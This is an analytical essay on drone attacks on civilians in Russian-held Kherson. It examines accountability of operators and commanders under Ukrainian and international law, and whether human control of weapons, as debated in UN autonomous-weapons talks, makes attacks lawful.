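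In July 2025 the Russian defence minister visited the headquarters of the Dnepr group. According to the Commission, Teplinsky briefed him on a new control system that allowed the group to use its drones "according to a unified plan", lose fewer of them and "keep track of their usage". Any army with thousands of drones would want such a system, if only to stop units from jamming each other or wasting aircraft. The quoted words don't mention civilians, but they are evidence that the headquarters could find out where its units were attacking, and perhaps what. The briefing took place about a year after the systematic attacks began, so it doesn't show that Teplinsky had this information from the start.

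The red-zone text is the closest thing to a published instruction. It also appeared on a channel that its owners call the official channel of the Dnepr group. If it is, someone working for the headquarters published the rule. A court would want to know who wrote the post, who approved it and whether operators received the same rule through military channels.

The Commission cites no written order to attack civilians. International courts don't require one and have inferred policies from the way forces organised their violence. I think the posts and the casualty figures together are strong evidence that some organisation in the chain of command encouraged these attacks.

 

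It is less clear how high the policy went. A regiment or the Dnepr group may have adopted it while the General Staff merely tolerated it. That would still be an organisational policy, but it would change which generals a prosecutor could charge and with which crimes.

### Six days without attacks

On 23 October 2026 Gerasimov announced that Russian forces would cease fire on the Kherson front from 4 a.m. on 27 October (Meduza, *Russia announces October 27 ceasefire on southern Ukraine's Kherson front*, 2026). This was the truce that allowed civilians to leave Oleshky. Both sides confirmed that it began on time (Meduza, *Ceasefire takes effect in Russian-occupied Oleshky amid humanitarian catastrophe*, 2026).

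During the truce, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in Kherson region, only from mines. If all 111 of the region's October casualties occurred in the 26 days before the truce, attacks and mines had been killing or injuring about four people a day, or around 25 over a period as long as the truce, which lasted almost six days. The expected number from attacks alone is a little lower, because some of the 111 were mine victims, but chance is still unlikely to explain why there were none.

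The general whom the Commission placed at the top of the chain could therefore announce a halt, and the units facing Kherson largely obeyed. This weakens any claim that commanders couldn't control the operators, but it doesn't prove that they ordered the earlier attacks. A complete ceasefire is also easier to enforce than an order to attack only soldiers, because any explosion violates it and nobody has to determine whether the people in a car were civilians. But a general who can stop all the drones for six days can presumably also ground a crew that posts video of its attack on a cyclist.

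### Ordering an attack and failing to stop one

The Rome Statute offers two main ways to hold these people responsible. Under Article 25, a person is responsible for crimes they commit, alone or with others, and for crimes they order, solicit or induce. If a commander tells an operator to attack everyone on the road and the operator deliberately drops a munition on a pedestrian, both can be guilty, the operator of committing the crime and the commander of ordering it.

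Acting under orders would not usually be a defence for the operator. Article 33 allows it only if the operator was legally obliged to obey the order and did not know it was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to kill civilians walking home is manifestly unlawful.

Article 25 also covers people who help commit a crime, including by providing the means, but only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. A case against Saldo would be difficult because drones have lawful military uses, and a prosecutor would have to show that he supplied them so that operators could attack civilians. His posts show only that he wanted to help the units.

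Command responsibility, under Article 28, applies even to commanders who did not order the crimes. The prosecutor must prove that forces under the commander's effective control committed crimes as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly. The prosecutor must also prove that the commander knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation.

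Teplinsky's formal authority over the units seems clear, and the truce suggests that they followed orders from above. He would struggle to argue that he could not have known about the attacks, because operators' videos had been public since 2024 and the Commission published its findings two months before he briefed the minister. A court would also need to see what measures he took inside the army. He might have issued warnings or disciplined crews without announcing it, though any such measures had little visible effect.

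Courts have sometimes been lenient with distant commanders. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic. They found, among other things, that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do from another country. This argument would be weaker for Teplinsky, because his headquarters directed the units and had a system for tracking their drones.

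Command responsibility might also help prosecutors who cannot identify a drone's operator. Earlier international tribunals accepted that prosecutors could identify a commander's subordinates by their unit, without naming each one. A prosecutor who knows only which regiment attacked an ambulance may still have a case against its commander.

This part of the law treats supervision as a form of human control. An operator controls one attack at a time, while a commander can change the rules for all attacks, review the recordings and decide who gets another drone. If a commander watches a video of an attack on a vegetable seller and sends the crew out again the next day, the commander, like the operator, has had the chance to stop the attacks and has let them continue.

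### The corporal's messages

In June 2025 a Ukrainian court convicted Stepan Suminin, a 22-year-old corporal in a Russian military intelligence brigade, of a war crime and sentenced him in his absence to 12 years. He was the first drone operator convicted in Kherson region, according to *Ukraine: "Any Male is a Target"*, published by the Institute for War & Peace Reporting, a charity that supports local journalism. The attack for which he was convicted took place on 12 May 2023, more than a year before the systematic campaign began.

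A married couple were walking down a street in the village of Odradokamianka when they heard a drone and hid in the bushes. The husband, Serhii, thought it had gone and stepped back onto the road to check. Suminin dropped a grenade near him, injuring his leg, chest and hand. Serhii said that he and his wife were in civilian clothes and carrying nothing, and that no soldiers were nearby.

Prosecutors could not identify the operator from the couple's testimony and fragments of the munition alone, but they also had Suminin's phone messages. On the day of the attack he sent his brother a photograph of a drone with two munitions attached and described in detail how people were wounded. He then sent a link to a local official's post about the wounded man. When his brother asked whether he had dropped it on civilians, Suminin replied that it made no difference to him and that "any male person is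 a target".

This is a rare account by an operator of how he chose his target. It confirms that he wasn't trying to distinguish civilians from soldiers, something the inquiries had to infer from video for many other attacks. His rule was broader than the red-zone rule for cars, and he was using it more than a year before the channels began posting red-zone maps in June 2024. It is unclear whether he invented the rule or learned it from others in his unit. In a voice message he said he had struck a designated target with guidance from "colleagues", so somebody else may have chosen Serhii.

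Suminin also wrote to his commander about the attack. IWPR describes the messages to both men as a confession, though it quotes only the ones to his brother. If the commander learned from the messages that Suminin had attacked a civilian, he had a duty to investigate or report it. Nearly two years later, a journalist from the Ukrainian outlet Slidstvo.Info phoned Suminin under a false identity. Suminin was still serving and said he had drone footage of himself hitting targets.

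Nobody appealed against the verdict, and it has taken effect. The sentence will run from the day of his arrest.

### Suspects, defendants and prisoners

A Ukrainian war crimes case begins when the authorities register a criminal proceeding. If they identify a suspect, they serve a notice of suspicion, which is a formal accusation but not yet a case in court. Prosecutors then send an indictment to a court, which decides whether the accused is guilty. When the accused is in Russia or occupied territory, all of this can happen in their absence (in absentia).

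Very few cases in Kherson region end in a conviction. IWPR cites Oleksii Butenko, who heads the war crimes department of the regional prosecutor's office. After Suminin's conviction, his office counted 35,286 proceedings for Russian war crimes of all kinds since the invasion. The authorities had served notices of suspicion on 158 people and sent indictments against 143 of them to court, and the courts had convicted 18. Drone attacks were the subject of 3,339 proceedings, of which only Suminin's had led to a conviction by then. Butenko said drone operators were especially hard to identify because they could be 5 to 15 kilometres from the place they attacked.

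The largest known case against drone operators in Kherson concerns the ten soldiers of the 404th regiment. Romanenko (2026), in *Ten Russians identified over drone "safari" attacks on civilians in Kherson Oblast*, reported the notices of suspicion on 9 June 2026. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU declares ruscists suspects in absentia for killing civilians in Kherson* gives the suspects' names and call signs. Its title refers to killing civilians, but the injuries it describes are wounds, burns and concussions, and it does not identify anyone who died.

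By September, prosecutors had sent an indictment against all ten to court, according to Censor.NET's *Investigation completed into 10 Russian military personnel involved in drone attacks*. They allege that the operators watched people in real time and selected them as targets, among them a man walking his dogs and a couple on one of Kherson's main streets. They accuse one soldier of twice attacking rescuers responding to earlier shelling. They also allege that operators dropped munitions near a hospital and marked ambulances. The prosecutors have not published the evidence connecting each attack to a particular man, and that connection will probably be the hardest part to prove.

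The ten men are all described as operators or ordinary servicemen, and none of their commanders is among them. In August, Ukraine's Prosecutor General, Ruslan Kravchenko, said investigators were also identifying the units and commanders who may be responsible for drone attacks, and in some cases already had names. ZMINA's *Ukraine investigates over 16,000 Russian drone strikes on civilians* (2026) reports his national figures, which include 967 people killed by short-range drones since 2022 and at least 43 attacks on people who had come to help the victims of an earlier strike. His total of more than 16,000 proceedings doesn't match the yearly numbers he gave, which add up to about 13,300.

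On 1 August 2025 a Ukrainian court sentenced Lieutenant Colonel Dmitry Zharkikh to life imprisonment in absentia for shelling the centre of Kherson in December 2022, according to IWPR's *Life Sentence Issued in First Verdict Over Kherson Shelling* (2025). The attack killed 13 civilians. Zharkikh commanded an artillery regiment, not drones, and he organised the shelling himself on orders from the Russian high command, according to *The first sentence for Kherson shelling* by Ukraine's Prosecutor General's Office. The court could therefore convict him for his own actions without deciding whether he had failed to supervise anyone.

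Suminin, Zharkikh and the ten defendants remain out of reach as long as they stay in Russia or territory it controls. The schoolteacher who received a life sentence for passing on soldiers' coordinates is the person most likely to be in a Ukrainian prison over drone attacks in Kherson. Because people operate the drones, it was possible to find a corporal, his messages and perhaps his commander, but Ukraine still has to take the men into custody. A conviction in absentia gives the victims an official finding and makes foreign travel riskier for the convicted person, but the evidence is less thoroughly tested because the accused isn't there to dispute it.

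### The International Criminal Court and a peace settlement

The ICC has jurisdiction over war crimes and crimes against humanity in Ukraine, even though Russia is not a member. Its arrest warrants for Putin and Maria Lvova-Belova, Russia's children's rights commissioner, concern the deportation of children. In June 2024 it issued one for Gerasimov over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system in 2022 and 2023. That warrant relies on both direct and command responsibility, so the judges have already accepted a command responsibility argument against him at an early stage. None of the three warrants covers the drone attacks, but the court can keep warrants secret, so there may be others.

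Euromaidan Press notes that the Commission makes its findings on the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". ICC judges use the same standard when they decide whether to issue an arrest warrant. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the ICC, unlike the Ukrainian courts, can't hold a trial without the accused present. The Commission's evidence might therefore be enough to start a case against a general, but it wouldn't be enough to convict him. Møse said the reports should contribute to prosecutions, which could also take place in other countries whose laws allow them to try war crimes committed abroad.

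Governments can impose sanctions without a trial or an arrest. The European Union sanctioned Gerasimov in 2014, and the United States did so in February 2022. Both acted before the campaign in Kherson began, so the sanctions can't have been a punishment for it, and they did not deter it.

Peace negotiations have so far done more to interrupt the attacks than to hold anyone responsible for them. The White House said US first lady Melania Trump had initiated the Oleshky agreement, according to Meduza's *Ukraine says ceasefire in Oleshky will last until November 1* (2026). David Arakhamia, a Ukrainian negotiator, called the agreement the biggest de-escalation since 2022.

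The 28-point peace plan that the US government proposed in November 2025 included a full amnesty for everyone involved in the war. If Ukraine accepted such a clause, it might have to drop the case against the ten operators and stop looking for their commanders. An amnesty between Russia and Ukraine would not by itself bind the ICC, although the UN Security Council can require the court to suspend a case for a year at a time.

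## What human control is said to secure, tested against Kherson

Governments, campaigners and philosophers give several reasons for keeping people in control of weapons, and the attacks in Kherson affect each reason differently. Some argue that machines are bad at recognising civilians, which is a prediction about how people and machines will behave. Others argue that it is degrading to die by a machine's decision, and they could hold that view even if machines made fewer mistakes, because it doesn't depend on a prediction.

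Published work that relates the Kherson attacks to this debate is hard to find, probably because the debate is about autonomous weapons, while human pilots flew the Kherson drones. The comparisons below are therefore inferences from the evidence about the attacks, not arguments that these governments and writers have made.

### Four reasons for keeping a person in control

The most common reason given for human control is that people can make legal judgements that machines cannot. At the final session of a round of UN talks on autonomous weapons, which opened on 31 August 2026, Panama's delegate said that distinction, proportionality and care in attack "require a great deal of human control and reasoning". The quotation comes from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more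 states agree*, Article 36, a British organisation that helped popularise the phrase "meaningful human control", similarly calls requirements for human judgement and control "vital to protecting the role of human decision makers" in the law of war.

*Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch, describes a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register only two armed people and a third running towards it. *Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, makes the more modest argument that a user who knows roughly where a weapon will apply force finds it "easier to make a legal and ethical judgement".

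People can also show mercy or refuse an order. *Losing Humanity* argued that compassion restrains soldiers from killing civilians, and that a dictator with robots would not have to worry about troops refusing to fire on their own people. Mercy can go further than the law requires. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he didn't shoot an enemy soldier, a lawful target, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands as he ran.

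A third claim is that human control gives us someone to hold responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity, it might be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who could not have predicted it, and pointless to blame the machine. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the UN talks that without meaningful human control of a weapon, nobody can be meaningfully responsible or accountable for it. Panama's delegate made the same point about identifying who is legally responsible for a war crime.

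The last claim is about what we owe the person who dies. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in a 2013 report that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have the power of life and death over humans. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, argued in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that it matters how people are killed, including how the decision to kill them was reached. Human Rights Watch adds that a machine can't understand the value of a life or what its loss means. This claim applies to soldiers as well as civilians.

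### What the treaty drafts and US policy require

A condition is necessary for a result if the result can't happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. Good eyesight may be necessary for flying a plane safely, but it does not guarantee a safe flight.

Nearly all official wording treats human control as necessary for lawful attacks. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), on a March 2016 expert meeting, refers to the control "necessary to ensure compliance" with the law of war. States have discussed the subject since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS) under the Convention on Conventional Weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft it was working on that December, says that context-appropriate "human judgement and control is needed to ensure" that lethal autonomous weapons comply with the law.

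The draft separately bans using these weapons to attack civilians. It also requires a responsible chain of command and requires states to investigate possible violations and suppress them. These provisions would be largely redundant if human control guaranteed lawful attacks.

The verb "ensure" makes such phrases easy to misread. "Control is needed to ensure compliance" allows that other things may be needed too, while "control ensures compliance" implies that control is enough. Russia came closest to the second version in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the convention's review conference. Its delegate called human control "an important element that ensures compliance" with the law of war, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

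Even Russia's delegate said human control was only one element among others. But he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Civilians would then depend heavily on existing law and on whatever control each army chose. By the time he spoke, Russian operators had been attacking civilians in Kherson for more than two years, with a person confirming the attacks.

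The United Kingdom rejected the idea that human control is enough. The United Nations transcript records its delegate telling the experts that human mechanisms of control were "only one facet of the broader set of controls" that compliance may require.

She was supporting the group chair's proposal to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel had objected to the old phrase because readers might take it to mean that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. Under the new wording, the control does not clearly have to be human, and could include limits on where a weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Greece also preferred the old wording, but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans would exercise the control.

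The ICRC's contribution is more relevant to Kherson. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. She also shared New Zealand's concern that compliance should be "carried through into action rather than stopping at the determination". An operator can correctly determine that the person on the screen is a civilian and attack anyway.

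The experts adopted their report on 4 September. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" set no new legal standard, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the final report did not fully reflect the experts' progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

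The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement in whose title it urged states to "act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". The states endorsed the experts' text but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the experts will instead write a document by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The United States had argued for a non-binding document. In October, the United States and Russia had both voted against a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, which passed by 163 votes to 5.

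This wording would not apply to the Kherson drones anyway. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the experts' report, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to 日本時事新聞, the definition leaves out attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide on the specific target and the timing. One delegation argued during the drafting that in such cases "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human", according to a United Nations transcript. The exclusion does not make those attacks lawful, but it rests on the assumption that the judgement worth protecting has taken place.

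The chair clarified that a system still counts as autonomous if people choose only a category of targets and the system works out which objects belong to it. This fits the "red zones" well, since "any moving vehicle in Antonivka" is such a category. An operator who applied that rule without asking who was in the car was doing a job that the experts would call autonomous if a machine did it.

US policy uses the word "judgment" rather than "control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It separately requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to follow the law of war, so their involvement alone doesn't make an attack lawful under the directive. The directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", as Sari (2026)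 notes, and doesn't mention what that person is trying to do.

In a working paper for the 2018 talks, the United States wrote that the key issue was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The drones over Kherson met that standard because they were very effective at carrying out their operators' intentions.

### The strong argument

None of these governments or organisations claims that human control is enough to make attacks lawful. The claim survives mostly as an impression, helped by what DiNapoli described as the reassuring sound of being in the loop. Written out, the argument behind it would be something like this:

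1. A person confirms each attack.
2. That person can identify the target.
3. That person is disposed to obey the law, and allowed to.
4. Therefore the attacks will be lawful.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is slightly too strong, because a careful and law-abiding operator can still make mistakes, such as underestimating how far fragments will fly. It would be fairer to conclude that the attacks will mostly be lawful.

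The Kherson attacks meet the first premise, since the operators flew the drones using live video and decided when to attack. They largely meet the second. The evidence is good for cyclists, people walking dogs and ambulances in daylight, but weaker for vans filmed from behind or people seen through a thermal camera at night.

The third premise fails. It assumes that the operator is disposed to obey the law and is allowed to act on that disposition, and either assumption can be false on its own. Corporal Suminin, whose messages to his brother helped to convict him, was not disposed to obey the law. The red-zone posts suggest a problem with the second assumption. If operators received the rule in those posts as an order, even one who wanted to spare a grocer's van may not have been allowed to. For most of the attacks, we can't tell whether the operator wanted to hit civilians or was obeying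 someone who did, but the argument fails in both cases.

More control of the same kind would probably not have helped. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against holding all weapons to one standard of human control, because milder forms might be enough for some defensive systems in very limited settings. They worry much more about weapons that act among civilians without human restraint. The drones in Kherson were also used among civilians, but their operators already had about as much control as any variable standard could require.

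Arms inspectors can check the first two premises on a test range by measuring the camera's resolution, the delay in the video link and the time an operator has to break off an attack. They can't measure what the operator will want to do in a year's time, which may be one reason so much of the debate is about interfaces, response times and predictability.

The value of what they can measure also depends on the third premise, because a sharper camera helps an operator who is looking for civilians to attack as much as one who is trying to spare them.

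### The four claims in Kherson

The claim about legal judgement is right about what people are able to do. The writers on Telegram could tell a taxi from a military vehicle and jeered at a man on a bus. Whoever wrote the text that made rescuers a "priority target" assumed that operators could recognise a rescuer. When Yurii, the vegetable seller, held garlic up to the camera, a person watching was well placed to work out what he meant.

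But the soldier in Human Rights Watch's story of the toy guns both understands the scene and cares that the family is harmless. The operators in Kherson often seem to have understood what they saw but not cared. Campaigners who compare people with machines therefore need to consider what each would do with the information, as well as how much each can recognise. The comparison of recognition also favours people less than it did in 2012, because machine image recognition has improved so much.

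Mercy is harder to assess because the record mostly leaves out operators who let someone go. We do know that mercy didn't prevent hundreds of attacks. Neither Kherson inquiry had an account from an operator who refused to attack a civilian, though such an operator would have had good reason to keep quiet.

Human Rights Watch's argument that a dictator's troops may refuse to fire on their own people also looks weaker after Kherson. Russia claims to have annexed the region and so counts its residents as Russia's own people, but this evidently did not lead enough drone operators to refuse. The operators may not have believed the claim. A few willing operators can also do a lot of harm, because each can fly many missions. A commander can give them the drones and move reluctant operators to other work, which isn't an option for a dictator who needs thousands of soldiers to clear a square.

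Human control in Kherson did much of what its defenders say it does for responsibility. Sparrow's responsibility problem does not arise there, because each attack had an operator who could see what they were doing, and often a commander who could have stopped them. Stop Killer Robots claimed only that human control is necessary for accountability. Accountability also requires an investigator who can identify the operator and a court that can reach them. Only one drone operator is known to have been convicted over attacks in Kherson, and he was convicted in his absence.

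Responsibility might also deter human operators, since the risk of prison gives them a reason to hesitate that a machine lacks, but only if they expect to be punished. Operators who publish videos of their attacks with jokes in the captions don't seem to expect it.

The claim about dignity has two versions, which have different implications for Kherson. Under one, we owe people only that a human being decides on their death, so the victims in Kherson got what we owed them. That seems a bad result for the theory, because a woman cycling to an appointment gains nothing from being targeted by a person rather than a program.

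The more plausible version is that people are owed a judgement by someone who takes their life seriously and looks for a reason not to kill them. The operators did not give their victims this. If Heyns is right, a machine couldn't give it either, so this version still supports the case against autonomous weapons. But it also implies that having a human decide makes respect for the person targeted possible, not certain.

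People can also degrade each other in ways that machines can't. A machine that killed a cyclist would not enjoy it or mock her injuries. The Commission found that publishing the footage was itself an outrage upon personal dignity. Committing that outrage required people who understood what the footage showed.

### Whose reasons should count

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is probably the best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to whole systems of people, machines and organisations, and set two conditions for them.

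One condition for human control, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts of the situation. The other, tracing, is that its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts, or ought to accept, that others may hold them responsible for what it does. A system might meet both conditions without anyone pressing a button at the last moment. The account is useful for Kherson because a system might also fail them when somebody does press the button.

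Tracing is the easier condition to apply. The operators knew what a munition does to a person, and Suminin described the wounds in detail to his brother. Tracing also requires a person to fully understand their own responsibility, and a conscript who thinks every cyclist is a soldier may not. But someone who ordered or allowed the attacks could also meet the condition, so it can be satisfied even if the operator is confused.

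Whether the drones met the tracking condition depends on whose reasons we count. The drones followed the operators' aims almost perfectly, turning when Pavlenko swerved and stopping above a man who hid under a tree. If those aims are the reasons that count, the attacks were under full control, so human control does not rule out murder. The same is true if we count the commanders' aims and the commanders wanted to empty the riverbank.

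A simple test is to change a morally important fact and see whether the outcome changes. Under the red-zone rule, the outcome is the same whoever is in the car, so the system of operator, drone and orders doesn't respond to the presence of civilians. The "priority target" text is worse, because an operator who follows it does respond to an ambulance's red cross, but treats it as a reason to attack when it is a reason not to.

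Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of *moral* reasons, and a wish to terrorise pensioners is not a moral reason. On the most natural reading, then, the standard has to come from outside the operator. In a paper on partly automated cars, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) asked whose reasons count and arranged reasons on a scale from the driver's immediate intentions to the plans and norms of other people and society. In war, the obvious candidate for the far end of that scale is the law of war, which Russia accepted when it joined Additional Protocol I.

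It follows that the drones were not under meaningful human control, even though a human steered them the whole way. I think this is the right way to read the theory, although it makes the operator part of what needs controlling, and most people don't use the phrase that way.

One drawback is that somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, and a Russian commander could say that stopping ammunition from reaching the river is a moral reason too. The law settles the matter for an unmarked car, because an operator who remains in doubt must treat it as civilian. The law gives less guidance in proportionality cases, and two decent people could disagree about what the system should be tracking.

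### What defenders of human control can answer

A campaigner can reply that human control was only ever supposed to be necessary for lawful use, not sufficient. The official texts and Stop Killer Robots' own wording support this. Kherson can't refute the claim that control is necessary, because that would require an example of weapons working lawfully without it, and the drones there always had an operator. Human control can still be a useful safeguard even though these operators misused it.

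I find this reply convincing as a defence of the campaign for a treaty. But a government that accepts it can no longer answer worries about a new weapon just by promising that a human will make the final decision. It would also have to say who that human is, what orders they have and what happens if they break the law.

A second reply is that deliberate crime and machine error are different problems. The experts' draft requires that people can switch a weapon off in time and that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission. It also calls on states to guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion too readily. According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico's delegate described predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations of meaningful human control. The draft also has a section on testing these weapons and understanding their effects,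 and Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) calls on states to turn that section into binding law. All of these are ways to stop a machine from doing something nobody intended. Murder is already a crime, and it would be unfair to blame a rule about machines for failing to prevent it.

The reply works well for the clearest attacks, such as those on marked ambulances, but less well for attacks on unmarked cars, where the operator may never have wondered who was inside. An operator who attacks whatever moves in a zone has stopped making a judgement, much like one who approves every target a computer suggests. We would say that human control had failed if the operator were approving the computer's targets, and it is hard to see why we should say otherwise just because a person chose the category of targets.

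Defenders could also build lawfulness into the definition, so that "meaningful" control means control by someone who intends to obey the law. Kherson would then no longer be a counterexample. There are reasons for this definition besides avoiding the counterexample. During the September session, Bangladesh's delegate asked for a human determination that the use of the system complies with international law, and for human judgement that "must remain meaningful" in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition also gives a principled reason to require more than an operator's presence.

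The claim that meaningful human control produces lawful attacks risks becoming true by definition, if control counts as meaningful only when the operator uses it lawfully. Under that definition, a civilian in Antonivka could not know whether the drone overhead was under meaningful control, and an official reviewing a new weapon could not certify that it would be. Bangladesh's version partly avoids this problem because somebody can record and check a determination. It still relies on the person making the determination honestly and, as New Zealand points out, then acting on it.

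A better definition would include things we can check before an attack, such as whether the operators' written orders forbid attacking civilians and whether the force punishes those who do. We could then test the claim that meaningful control makes attacks more lawful, since it could turn out to be false.

The last reply is that one campaign by one army is no evidence about forces that try to follow the law. This is correct about frequency. We can't infer from Kherson how often human operators in general attack civilians, and the attacks there disprove the claim that human control always secures lawful attacks, but not the claim that it usually does.

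Forces that try to follow the law can fail for a different reason. In August 2021 US forces watched an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, drive around Kabul for about eight hours, mistook him for an Islamic State bomber, and killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children. People confirmed that attack too, with far more time than the operator who followed Pavlenko had. In Kabul, the premise about identifying the target failed. Better information could have saved Ahmadi, but it would not have helped Pavlenko unless the operator also wanted to spare civilians.

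A treaty would also have to work when applied to forces that do not follow the law. The states meeting in Geneva, including Russia, are writing rules for every country that joins.

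## Safeguards that do not depend on the operator's good faith

An operator who wants to hit civilians, or has orders to, can be restrained only by safeguards that someone else puts in place: limits built in by the manufacturer, records that outsiders can check, or software that blocks unlawful attacks. How well these safeguards would work in Kherson depends largely on whether the Russian command could remove them.

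### Limits set by manufacturers

Besides the 27 attacks with DJI drones, Human Rights Watch confirmed two with drones made by Autel, another Chinese company, and one with a VT-40 made by Sudoplatov, a Russian group that calls itself a volunteer organisation and builds drones for the Russian military. Of the three manufacturers, only DJI and Autel had any obvious reason to restrict how the Russian army used their products.

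Between 17 August and 2 December 2024, the Telegram channel "From Mariupol to the Carpathians" openly posted photographs of 103 DJI drones in their packaging. It said that donors, whom it did not name, had given them to Russian units in the Kherson region. Human Rights Watch says such drones usually cost between a few hundred and 2,000 dollars, so all 103 probably cost no more than about 206,000 dollars. A company's refusal to sell to an army has little effect if private supporters can afford to equip it.

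Both companies forbid combat use. DJI told Human Rights Watch that it had suspended its own business in Russia and Ukraine and removed its flight software for consumer drones from the app stores in both countries. It also said it required its distributors to block sales to customers who might use the drones to cause harm. The researchers found purchase receipts on Telegram that seemed to come from authorised DJI resellers in Russia. DJI replied that these shops were not authorised, which may be true but doesn't explain where the shops got the drones.

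DJI also wrote that it cannot monitor how people use its drones or disable them remotely, and that monitoring would violate its customers' privacy. The privacy argument has some force, because a company that could watch and ground any of its drones could do this to journalists and rescue teams too, and a government could order it to.

A limit stored on the drone needs no monitoring. Autel says it uses geofencing, software that stops a drone from operating in certain places, to block its drones in Russia and Ukraine. The two attacks with Autel drones in Kherson show that the restriction was either missing from those aircraft or failed. DJI has also used geofencing, mainly around airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced most of its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings, saying that the operator bears final responsibility. Warnings may be reasonable for hobbyists,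 but they do not stop an operator who intends to do harm.

A working geofence over Kherson might have prevented many of the 27 attacks with DJI drones. It would also have prevented lawful attacks on soldiers, because it blocks flights whatever the target. Ukrainian forces use DJI drones too, so it would have grounded some of theirs. It would not have stopped drones made for the Russian army. Sudoplatov, which reposted videos of what it said were its own drones attacking in Kherson, is unlikely to install a restriction that keeps them out of the city.

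Human Rights Watch asks less of the companies than this. It wants them to let the public report unlawful attacks, pass the reports on to authorised retailers, and require the retailers to restrict purchases by the customers concerned. Retailers could have acted on the photographs of the 103 drones if anyone had traced the drones to a seller. But by then the drones had already reached the units, and this approach works only when the seller is still authorised.

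### Chinese export controls

China, where DJI and Autel are based, can restrict the supply of drones in ways that a company can't. It introduced controls on some drones in 2023. On 31 July 2024, at the end of the month in which the Commission says the systematic attacks began, the commerce ministry announced that it would lift temporary controls on certain consumer drones, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024). At the same time, it banned the export of other civilian drones for military purposes. VOI's *China Tightens Civilian Drone Export Rules To Prevent Military Use From September* (2024) explains that the ban applies only if the exporter knows about the military use. An exporter who sells to a wholesaler will often not know who will fly the drone.

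China's drone export rules became stricter in 2026, though not always in ways that affect Russia. *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains* (McNabb, 2026) describes a tougher review that China introduced in August, but only for exports to the United States. Broader rules took effect on 18 November. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that they require a licence for drones that can fly out of the operator's sight and stay in the air for at least three hours. Exporters can use a simpler procedure for drones that fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and remain stable in gusts of at least 46.3 km/h.

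The stricter rule probably does not cover most of the drones identified in Kherson, since their batteries last an hour at most. The simpler procedure may not cover them either. DJI says its Mavic 3 models, which were among the 103 drones in the photographs, can withstand winds of 12 metres per second, or about 43 km/h. If Chinese officials go by that figure, these models fall just below the threshold.

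The controls on parts could matter more. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports that exporters now need licences for certain engines, radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors. The article is mainly about the Shahed, a much larger long-range attack drone, but small Russian-made drones also need motors and speed controllers. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China for the new rules but said they did not cover some critical components. By early December the rules were less than three weeks old, too recent to have had a visible effect in Kherson.

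Export controls have one advantage over the other safeguards because no Russian general can disable them. China has a great deal of leverage here, since it supplies Russia with nearly 90 per cent of the critical technology restricted by Western sanctions, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Moscow Times. But the Chinese government would have to be willing to use that leverage, and a shortage of drones would not by itself change how operators choose their targets. A commander with half as many drones might save them for soldiers, but one who wanted to drive civilians from the riverbank might keep attacking them.

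### What a flight log could prove

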